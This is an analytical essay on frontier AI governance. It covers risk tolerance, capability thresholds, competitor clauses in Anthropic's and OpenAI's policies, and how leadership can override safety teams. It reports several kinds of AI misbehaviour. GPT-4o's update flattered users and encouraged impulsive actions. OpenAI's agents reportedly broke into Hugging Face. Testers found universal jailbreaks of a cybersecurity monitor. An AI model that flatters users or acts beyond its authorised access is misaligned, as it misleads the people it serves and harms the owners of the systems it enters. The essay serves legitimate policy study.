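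To notice omissions, readers need to know what the report should have contained. METR's most important discovery in 2025 came from asking a question, and Apollo, which has never worked inside the company for so long, will need to ask many. Employees start out knowing more. Anthropic let its technical staff read the unredacted pilot report, and METR asked the company to also show employees its answers to the list of assumptions. METR also asked whether anyone had made a whistleblowing report about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy relating to sabotage risks. That is mildly reassuring if employees had read the documents closely and felt free to object, but means little otherwise.

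## Who decides how much remaining risk is acceptable

Even a complete, correct and unredacted risk report can leave open whether the company should go ahead. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year. Whether that residual risk is too high depends on what the model is good for, who would suffer if things went wrong, and how careful one ought to be with other people's lives. The level of residual risk that a decision-maker is prepared to accept is called its risk tolerance. Another question is whose risk tolerance should count.

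How large a risk is and whether it is worth taking are separate questions that are easy to confuse. When METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, it was judging only the size of the risk. Experience in testing or building models makes the opinions of METR and Anthropic's engineers on that question worth having, but it gives neither group special standing to say that a very low risk is worth taking.

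### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most thresholds in companies' safety frameworks describe capabilities. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A risk threshold would limit the harm itself, for example by forbidding any model that raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than a stated amount. A model poses less risk if only vetted researchers can use it than if it is on a public website, even though its capabilities are the same.

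Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they directly specify how much risk is too much, but harder to apply because nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

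As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 groups try to make a biological weapon each year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If the public will tolerate an increase of one percentage point, a model may at most double each group's chance. Testers can then check whether the model more than doubles a novice's success rate. But if there are 1,000 such groups, the same tolerance lets the model raise each group's chance by only about a tenth. Testers who don't know how many groups there are can't tell which capability threshold is right, however good their laboratory work is.

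This example limits marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. Absolute risk is the risk the model poses regardless of what else exists. If an equally capable rival model is already on the market, a second one may add almost no marginal risk, even though someone could use it to kill thousands of people.

Marginal risk also depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI measures its High biological threshold against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates like these matter because small increases in risk can compound when the baseline moves with each release. If each new model could be 10% riskier than the best one available, ten releases in a row could each pass the test and together multiply the risk by about 2.6.

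### How companies word their standards

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do by considering the model's capabilities, the threat, the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain. Its later Frontier Governance Framework permits deployment if residual risk is within "acceptable levels". OpenAI assesses this by reviewing its capability tiers, adding safety margins and making a holistic judgement.

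The February 2026 launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, gives some idea of what "sufficiently" can cover. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes tests of an automated monitor meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a safeguard across many different requests. They found six that worked on every test request and 14 that worked on most. OpenAI decided not to delay the launch, citing the nature of the jailbreaks and the depth of its other safeguards. AISI also developed a universal jailbreak, in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, this jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests.

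OpenAI may have been right to launch anyway. The monitor was only one layer of protection, and the company could also suspend suspicious users' accounts. But OpenAI didn't state how much risk it would accept, so even an outsider who knew all of these results couldn't check whether the remaining risk was within the company's limit.

Google DeepMind's wording is no more precise. When it announced the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, it referred to analyses showing that risks had been "reduced to manageable levels".

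Anthropic described the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". This is more candid than a claim of safety, but it estimates the risk without setting a limit on how much is acceptable. Anthropic's policy also does not tie such descriptions to particular actions. The company released its next model less than three weeks after raising its misalignment rating to "low".

In the version of its policy that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Its risk reports must now weigh the risks against the benefits instead. This standard has some merit, because nobody should accept even a small risk without some benefit in return. But unless the company also sets an upper limit on risk, it could justify almost any risk if a model were useful enough.

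### What "low" could mean

Five companies each call their risk "low", and each means a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. If the risks are independent and stay constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe in t years with n companies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ,

where p is each company's yearly risk. Over ten years this comes to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or just over 39%.

If "low" means 0.01% instead, the total is about 0.5%. Most people would call a 1 in 10,000 chance low, and many would say the same of 1 in 100, so the public can't tell from the word "low" how much total risk it is accepting.

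Independence is a strong assumption because companies use similar methods and may share the same blind spots. In the extreme case where they all fail in the same years, the ten-year figure at 1% falls to about 10%. Rising capabilities could raise the figure by making each year riskier than the last. No company has adopted either of these percentages as its tolerance. The example illustrates how much risk they would allow.

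A company looking only at its own models could easily miss how risk adds up across companies and years. For five companies together to stay under a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years, each would have to keep its yearly risk to about 1 in 5,000. Somebody has to choose the overall limit and divide it among the companies, and no single developer can do this for the others.

### Numerical tolerances in nuclear power and aviation

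Regulators of other dangerous technologies have put numbers on the risks they are willing to accept:

| Regulator | Risk covered | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, safety goals of 1986 | Prompt death in a reactor accident, for an average person living near the plant | At most 0.1% of that person's risk of prompt death from all other accidents |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Safety Assessment Principles* | Accidents at a nuclear site that would kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year as the level a new plant should at least meet, and 1 in 10 million as the objective |
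| US Federal Aviation Administration, guidance on aircraft systems | Each system failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |

These figures are much stricter than those in the five-company example. A developer with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing at least 100 people would pose ten times the risk allowed by the British minimum standard for a new nuclear plant, and 1,000 times the risk set as the objective. At 1 in 100, the risk would be 1,000 times the minimum standard and 100,000 times the objective.

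The American nuclear goals guide the Commission's regulation but are not licence conditions. British operators must meet the minimum level and also reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adding protections until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They have to satisfy a regulator that they have done enough, which distinguishes their duty from OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", although the two might sound similar.

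The numbers are partly conventions. Past experience suggested to aviation regulators that there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 potential catastrophic failures, and divided by 100 to get a limit of one per billion flight hours for each. They could reasonably have picked a different number, but the number and the reasoning behind it are public, and a manufacturer can't loosen the limit on the grounds that a competitor's aircraft is less safe.

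Numerical limits also leave room for error, because a regulator that sets them still depends on whoever classifies the danger. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of the flight-control software involved as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly, so the strictest limit never applied.

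Risk is harder to estimate for AI developers than for either industry. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times and look up how often similar valves have failed. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems causing or nearly causing mass casualties, and a malicious user or a deceptive model may adapt to the defences. So copying the figure of 1 in a billion would achieve little at present. The AI industry could more easily adopt the division of labour, in which a public body states the tolerance and the company has to show that it meets it.

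### Anthropic's competitor clauses

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its old commitment with version 3.0 of its policy, which introduced the industry-wide recommendations that it doesn't unconditionally promise to follow. Anthropic also listed three situations in which the conduct of its competitors would determine its obligations:

- Anthropic is ahead. It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
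- Every relevant competitor is careful. Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. It will match or exceed their overall protections, and delay if it can't yet do so.
- A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

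Neither promise to delay applies until Anthropic has concluded that a model is "highly capable", meaning that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The promises also don't cover the case where a commitment would be most desirable, when a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic then has neither a significant lead nor evidence that everyone is careful, so it hasn't promised to delay.

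Anthropic remains free to pause anyway. It amended the policy in April 2026 to make this explicit, and in the July 2026 version it stated that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the clauses don't cover. It has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is limited. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's absolute risk is high, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and of its own efforts to warn the public. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the risk report.

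These disclosures are worthwhile, but Anthropic could acknowledge a high absolute risk, publish the required analysis, obtain the approvals and proceed, all without breaking its policy.

### Is it right to make safety depend on competitors?

Anthropic mainly argued that society cares about the combined risk from all developers. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful of them set the pace, while the one that pauses loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

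The argument depends on how much good the careful company does by staying in the race. Suppose its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is 1% and its careless rival's is 3%, independently. With both active, the total is just under 4%. If the careful company pauses and the rival's risk doesn't change, the total falls to 3%. The pause makes the world less safe only if the rival's risk rises above the original total, perhaps because the rival wins the customers, hires the researchers or loses a good example to copy. That could happen, but it is an empirical claim, and Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of the effect.

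A company is poorly placed to judge this influence in its own case, because its investors also want it to stay in the race. Its competitors can make the same argument. If each of the five companies believes it is more responsible than the rest, none pauses, even if all would prefer that everyone did.

Conditional commitments can help with this because a promise to match careful competitors gives them a reason to be careful, which an unconditional promise doesn't. But Anthropic's version requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so a single secretive or reckless company can release Anthropic from the obligation. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

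According to GovAI, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models hadn't crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Weakening the consequences should make it easier to be honest about capabilities. The new policy doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a company that wants to avoid a delay now also has a reason to conclude that a competitor is close behind.

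Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One reader objected in a comment on the LessWrong copy that the earlier text clearly communicated an unconditional policy, and that Anthropic could have said so if it had meant its commitment to depend on others.

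The commenter seems right about what the old policy would have led most people to expect. A right to amend a promise differs from a condition within it, because a company that amends its promise has to explain publicly why it is changing course, while a company whose condition isn't met carries on.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI had a competitor clause before Anthropic's rewrite. Its April 2025 framework lets it adjust required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has occurred. It must then judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

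OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's approach because it requires evidence that a competitor has already acted, whereas Anthropic can decline to pause if a competitor might soon catch up. OpenAI's standard also stays in place unless someone triggers the clause.

Clauses of this kind could ratchet risk upwards. If one company weakens its protections and a second moves part of the way towards it, a third then compares itself with two weak competitors. OpenAI's clause requires it to stay more protective than the other developer, but this means the least careful company sets the minimum. The test of overall risk should prevent this decline if OpenAI applies it to the combined effect of several adjustments. If OpenAI assesses each adjustment separately, increases in risk that are individually too small to be "meaningful" could add up to a meaningful increase.

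If a competitor later improves its safeguards, the reason for the adjustment disappears, but the clause doesn't commit OpenAI to restoring its old standard.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company that writes its own standard also gets to interpret it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Days after the launch, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards its own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides.

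The disagreement is about a table in the Preparedness Framework. In the row for High cybersecurity capability, one column describes the risks, including a model that could get around OpenAI's own technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Another column lists the safeguards, including protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, but contains no condition about autonomy.

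OpenAI reads the columns together and concludes that a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need the misalignment safeguards, because the risk they address arises only if the model is autonomous. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. The Midas Project reads the safeguards column as written, so that High capability in cybersecurity is enough to require them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

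OpenAI's reading fits the table, since one would expect safeguards to match risks. But elsewhere in the framework, under long-range autonomy, OpenAI calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any tracked category. If the requirement in the cybersecurity row also depended on autonomy, it would largely repeat this one. That favours the Midas Project's reading, though not decisively, because policy documents are often repetitive.

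Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. In its system card, OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests for this and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgement. It had treated the same model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability. OpenAI thus added safeguards when it was uncertain about cyber capability, but not when it was uncertain about autonomy. It also acknowledged that it monitored internal use after the fact, and that this monitoring wouldn't have been adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks. It did, however, see signs that the model had a low propensity for misalignment.

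California's Attorney General would not say whether the state was investigating. OpenAI now designates the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that satisfies SB 53 and says the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond what the law requires, which might further complicate a legal case.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that these models clearly did have long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reports that several experts also thought the models had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

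The definition again left room for doubt. One route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the threshold, but accepted that the flaws in this case might not have been severe enough. Outsiders could ask only OpenAI whether its promise to halt applied, and it didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It said that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

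Anthropic made a similar choice about its own threshold in July 2026. It decided that a model wouldn't cross the threshold if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed down so that overall progress stayed constant. This was sensible because the threshold is supposed to detect runaway acceleration. But the threshold also determines when Anthropic's promises to delay apply, so in making this technical clarification, Anthropic also decided part of the question of how much risk it may take.

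### What the law leaves to the developer

SB 53 specifies how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but it doesn't set a maximum probability for one. A large developer must describe its thresholds, how it assesses them and how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. It must also follow its framework, so it violates the law if it departs from its own risk tolerance. But a departure can be shown only if the tolerance is clear enough, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

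The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about the method. Signatories have to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explain how they use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They also have to allow a margin for error. If the risk isn't acceptable, they can't simply proceed, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. But they choose the tiers themselves, mostly in terms of capabilities. The AI Office can question their choice, which is more than California offers, but it has no official number to compare it with, such as the British figure of 1 in 100,000 a year.

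### Should the people who bear the risk have a say?

If an AI system helps someone start a pandemic, most victims will never have dealt with the company that built it, so they can't protect themselves by choosing a different product. The company may be unable to pay for all the damage, which could exceed everything it owns, and its owners can lose no more than they invested. The company's share of the possible gains is much larger than its share of the possible losses, so it may accept more risk than the public would, even if it calculates the risk perfectly.

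Knowing how models work doesn't help much in deciding whether the risk is worth taking, which is the usual argument for leaving the decision to a body that answers to the people affected. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung similarly regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds.

One objection to a legal limit on risk is that nobody can enforce it if nobody can measure the risk. Worse, if the law allowed a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, companies might skew their estimates to arrive at 1 in 12,000. This is a good reason not to make numerical estimates the only test today. It is a weaker reason to let companies choose how much risk is acceptable, because they face the same uncertainty as regulators and can't be very confident in that judgment. In the meantime, a public body could set capability thresholds or decide who has the burden of proof when the evidence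 is unclear.

Public bodies may also lack the expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, points out that there are no agreed ways to evaluate loss of control, or even cyber and biological capabilities. The proposed solution was for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to develop them later with the companies it would be measuring. A regulator that depends on companies for its measurements could also adopt their tolerance for risk. Still, deciding that a 1% yearly chance of mass death is too high takes less technical knowledge than working out whether a given model poses one. The lack of expertise mainly makes it harder to check risk estimates, which companies could continue to produce.

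The harm from being too careful is harder to dismiss. A delayed model might have helped researchers find a treatment, and the people who would have benefited didn't choose the delay any more than the victims of an attack choose the risk. Regulators may neglect these people, because they would be blamed far more for allowing a disaster than for postponing a cure. Companies have the opposite bias, since many of the forgone benefits are sales they would have made. If the benefits go mostly to the public, that seems a reason to let someone acting for the public weigh them, with an explicit duty to consider the harm from delay.

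It is also unclear who the relevant public is. A pandemic that began with an American model would spread to other countries, and neither California nor the US government is accountable to the people of Nigeria or Brazil. A risk limit set by one country would represent only some of the people at risk, and a careless developer elsewhere could ignore it. The same problem led Anthropic to include its competitor clauses. Governments can at least negotiate a common limit and enforce it at home, whereas companies that agree to delay their products might breach competition law.

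## How company leadership can override its safety teams

As long as no public body limits the risk that AI companies may take, each company's leadership effectively sets the limit whenever it approves a release. An override is a decision by leadership to proceed despite a warning from the staff responsible for safety, or to proceed when nobody has been in a position to give one.

An override isn't necessarily wrongdoing, since a chief executive who overrules a weak objection may be making a good decision. Bad releases can also happen without an override, because safety staff and executives can make the same mistake.

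### Five forms of override

Leadership can override a safety team in at least five ways:

- Rejecting a recommendation. The safety staff advise against a release, or ask for more safeguards, and leadership goes ahead as planned.
- Skipping the review. Leadership decides without asking, or classifies the product as one that needs no review.
- Fixing the launch date first. The staff run their tests, but only in whatever time remains before a date that leadership has already chosen.
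- Rewriting the rule. Leadership changes the threshold or requirement that would have held the model back.
- Dissolving or reassigning the team. The people who might have objected no longer work on the question, or no longer have the staff or computing power to answer it.

An override leaves a clear record only when leadership rejects a safety team's recommendation, because that produces two documents that disagree. OpenAI has to document its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. This record is internal. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, but it doesn't have to include the advice that leadership rejected.

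The other four kinds of override leave no contradiction in the company's records. If leadership skips the review, there is no recommendation to contradict, and if it rewrites the rule, the model complies with the new version. Each of the four also has an ordinary explanation, since every product has a launch date, rules go out of date and companies often reorganise. To tell an override from normal management, an outsider has to find out what the safety staff thought at the time, which is usually the hardest thing to learn.

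A fixed launch date can also change the safety team's advice. Suppose testers need three weeks on average to find a serious flaw, and their chance of finding it each day stays the same until they find it. Their chance of finding it within t weeks is 1 − e^(−t/3), or 28% in one week and 74% in four. A team that gets one week will probably report, truthfully, that it found no serious flaw, and leadership can then launch on schedule while fully following the team's advice.

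Rewritten rules are the easiest of these to misread. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability and allowed deployment only if a model scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). The April 2025 version dropped both the persuasion category and the score requirement. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) described the first change as OpenAI no longer considering mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address the problem through usage rules and misuse investigations. It replaced the post-safeguard scores because it had come to think that rerunning capability tests on a model with its safeguards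 switched on was a flawed way to check the safeguards.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, he was referring to OpenAI abandoning an earlier promise to test versions of its models that were fine-tuned for risky fields such as bioengineering. OpenAI's change log mentions techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities but doesn't mention the abandoned promise.

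None of this establishes an override. A rewrite counts as an override if it removes a requirement that was about to delay a model and the safety staff advised against removing it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's safety staff opposed the new version, and the company told Obsolete that the outgoing head of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, had been closely involved in preparing it. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and at least one of them tightened outside oversight. A company that can change its rules every few weeks has little need to break them, but the number of rewrites doesn't show that either condition was met.

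### Who decides at OpenAI

Under the April 2025 framework, a decision to release a model passes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or expert testing, if the evidence is too thin.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the planned protections and the residual risk in a Safeguards Report.
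4. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI wants its recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
6. The Safety and Security Committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

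The advisory group cannot block decisions. OpenAI explicitly says that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". This is a sensible way to stop the group from blocking a decision by never finishing its review, but OpenAI doesn't restrict the rule to cases of delay. As written, it also lets the chief executive bypass the group when it is ready to object.

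Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, and may reappoint members after their one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision, so even a majority of members who object to a release depend on the chair to put their view forward. Members who want another term depend on leadership, like an outside evaluator who hopes for another contract, but they also draw a salary from the company.

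The board is the first body in the process that, at least formally, doesn't owe its position to the chief executive. In September 2024 OpenAI turned the Safety and Security Committee into an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman, who had been on the original committee, was no longer a member. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* and SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* both reported that the committee could delay a launch until its safety concerns were resolved. Quartz also reported that leadership would have to brief the committee on major releases.

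The framework published seven months later is less definite about the committee's powers. The committee "will be given visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI doesn't mention the committee having the power to delay a release, or require leadership to wait for the committee before launching. The committee may still have that power under other rules. If it doesn't, the board can intervene only if directors hear about a dispute in time, and they would mostly hear about it from executives involved in the dispute.

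OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026 makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must also show material changes to the framework to the board committee and the Irish directors, and publish those changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

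These additions make it easier to notice when a rule has been rewritten and give regulators a legal entity to hold responsible, but they hardly affect who decides. OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the 2025 Preparedness Framework for details of its deployment governance, so the chief executive keeps the final say and the advisory group still cannot block a launch. The directors see changes to the framework "for oversight", which isn't the same as having to approve them.

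### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve releases. On paper, this gives one person responsible for safety the power to block a release, which nobody on OpenAI's advisory group has. But the officer is less independent than the role suggests. AI Productivity identified Jared Kaplan as the officer after the policy's first year, and Sam McCandlish held the role in 2026. Both are co-founders of Anthropic, with long ties to its chief executive and presumably large stakes in the company.

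In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that version 3.0 of the policy contains no gate before deployment. The officer's approval is a kind of gate, but no test result obliges the officer to withhold it. The two executives can read an alarming risk report and still proceed with deployment. Thezvi nevertheless accepted Holden Karnofsky's argument that people will write more honest and complete reports if a bad report doesn't automatically stop a release.

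Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust both stand above the executives. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors, and Anthropic designed the trust to elect a majority of the board. But a risk report needs approval from these two bodies only when the company relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk. The executives who relied on that argument would probably also decide whether it played "a major role".

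Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The Trust reportedly had not requested a review of the August 2026 report. This may mean little, because METR and SecureBio were reviewing parts of Anthropic's reports anyway. Still, the trustees are among the few people who can order a check that the executives didn't ask for, and if they never use that power, the executives have little reason to expect such a check. Anthropic must also obtain an independent review if a report on a "highly capable" model is significantly redacted, but according to GovAI, the company itself judges whether the redactions are significant.

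Google DeepMind has published less about its decisions. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a critical capability level could go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" judged the safety case adequate. The framework named several internal councils that might make this judgment. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led one, and the chief operating officer co-chaired another. This rule is firmer than OpenAI's because the body had to approve the safety case, while OpenAI's group only makes recommendations. But senior executives were involved in both releasing models and judging their safety, and the framework didn't specify who appointed the councils or whether the chief executive could overrule them.

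| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Whether it can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, for one-year terms | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board, from among its members | Company processes, and any reports it requests | It can review a decision, which the full board can reverse |
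| Board of OpenAI Ireland | Presumably its parent company | Material changes to the 2026 framework | OpenAI gives it oversight but mentions no veto |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | The full risk assessment | Yes, by withholding approval |
| Anthropic's board | The Trust is meant to elect a majority | The executives' determination on risk | It can refuse to approve a risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk |
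| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Regular briefings, and outside reviews that it requests | The same as the board |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Not stated in the framework | The safety case | Yes, for general release of a model at a critical capability level |

### Two launches of GPT-4o

The two best-known disputes about overrides at OpenAI concern the same model, GPT-4o. The first is a possible case of setting the launch date before safety testing was finished. In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch, and that "we basically failed at the process".

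The compressed testing schedule is well documented, and both sides agree on it. An anonymous representative of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that the tests had taken place in a single week, which was enough time but "squeezed". OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The claim that the compression made the tests inadequate is an allegation, and the claim that leadership would have launched whatever the tests found is a further inference. The early party invitation is better evidence of what executives expected than of what they would have done about a bad result.

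OpenAI later published its results, which rated the model "medium" overall and therefore fit for release under the rules of the time. The rating suggests the hurry did no serious damage this time, but it can't fully justify the schedule because it came from the compressed process.

Complaints about rushed testing came up again in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that its practices remained "really rigorous" and that such descriptions weren't very fair. By then it had also released another model, GPT-4.1, without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI may have tested the model without publishing the results, though to an outsider this looks like a skipped review. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether a model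 needs review, which is a useful protection if leadership brings such cases to the group.

The second GPT-4o dispute began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The model would, for example, validate users' doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. It explained that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a trial had liked the new version, but that some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand had felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had decided to launch anyway because of the positive results, which it later described as "the wrong call".

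OpenAI has acknowledged that people inside the company had misgivings before the release and that it went ahead anyway. The case fits the definition of an override only loosely. The testers had commented on the model's tone and style but hadn't identified flattery as the problem, and they had made no formal recommendation. OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided, so the senior executives may not have known of the misgivings.

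The case also shows how an organisation can discount a warning without anyone being reckless. Two sets of quantitative results supported the launch, and a few people's intuition counted against it. OpenAI then promised to block launches over behavioural problems even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. The public knows about the episode because millions of users could see the result within days. If testers had felt uneasy about a model's willingness to deceive its developers, a launch might have gone ahead in the same way, with nothing for users to notice.

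### The break-up of the Preparedness team

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. This happened a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI called the change streamlining, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company was preparing for a stock market listing, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests".

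On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. TNW, which admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, points out that OpenAI's and the Financial Times's accounts describe much the same arrangement. They differ on whether a team still exists when its members work under separate leaders in other teams.

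Headlines also overstated how new the arrangement was. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was spread across several teams and that the company had consolidated its governance under the Safety Advisory Group. The previous head of Preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had recently left the role to work on healthcare. His predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, had moved to other research in July 2024. OpenAI announced neither change. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team, and about five months later he moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself.

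This history makes it less likely that OpenAI broke up the team in July because of something the team had said about Hugging Face. But a function that loses its leader about once a year will struggle to gain the standing to oppose an executive. OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than humans, and its team on readiness for human-level AI. Fortune reported that Superalignment had never received the computing power that OpenAI promised it. The framework makes leadership responsible for providing resources, so executives can weaken a team without restructuring it.

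There is a reasonable argument for spreading safety work across engineering teams. TNW notes that a central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who sit beside the engineers may spot trouble earlier. Many security departments have moved in this direction for the same reason.

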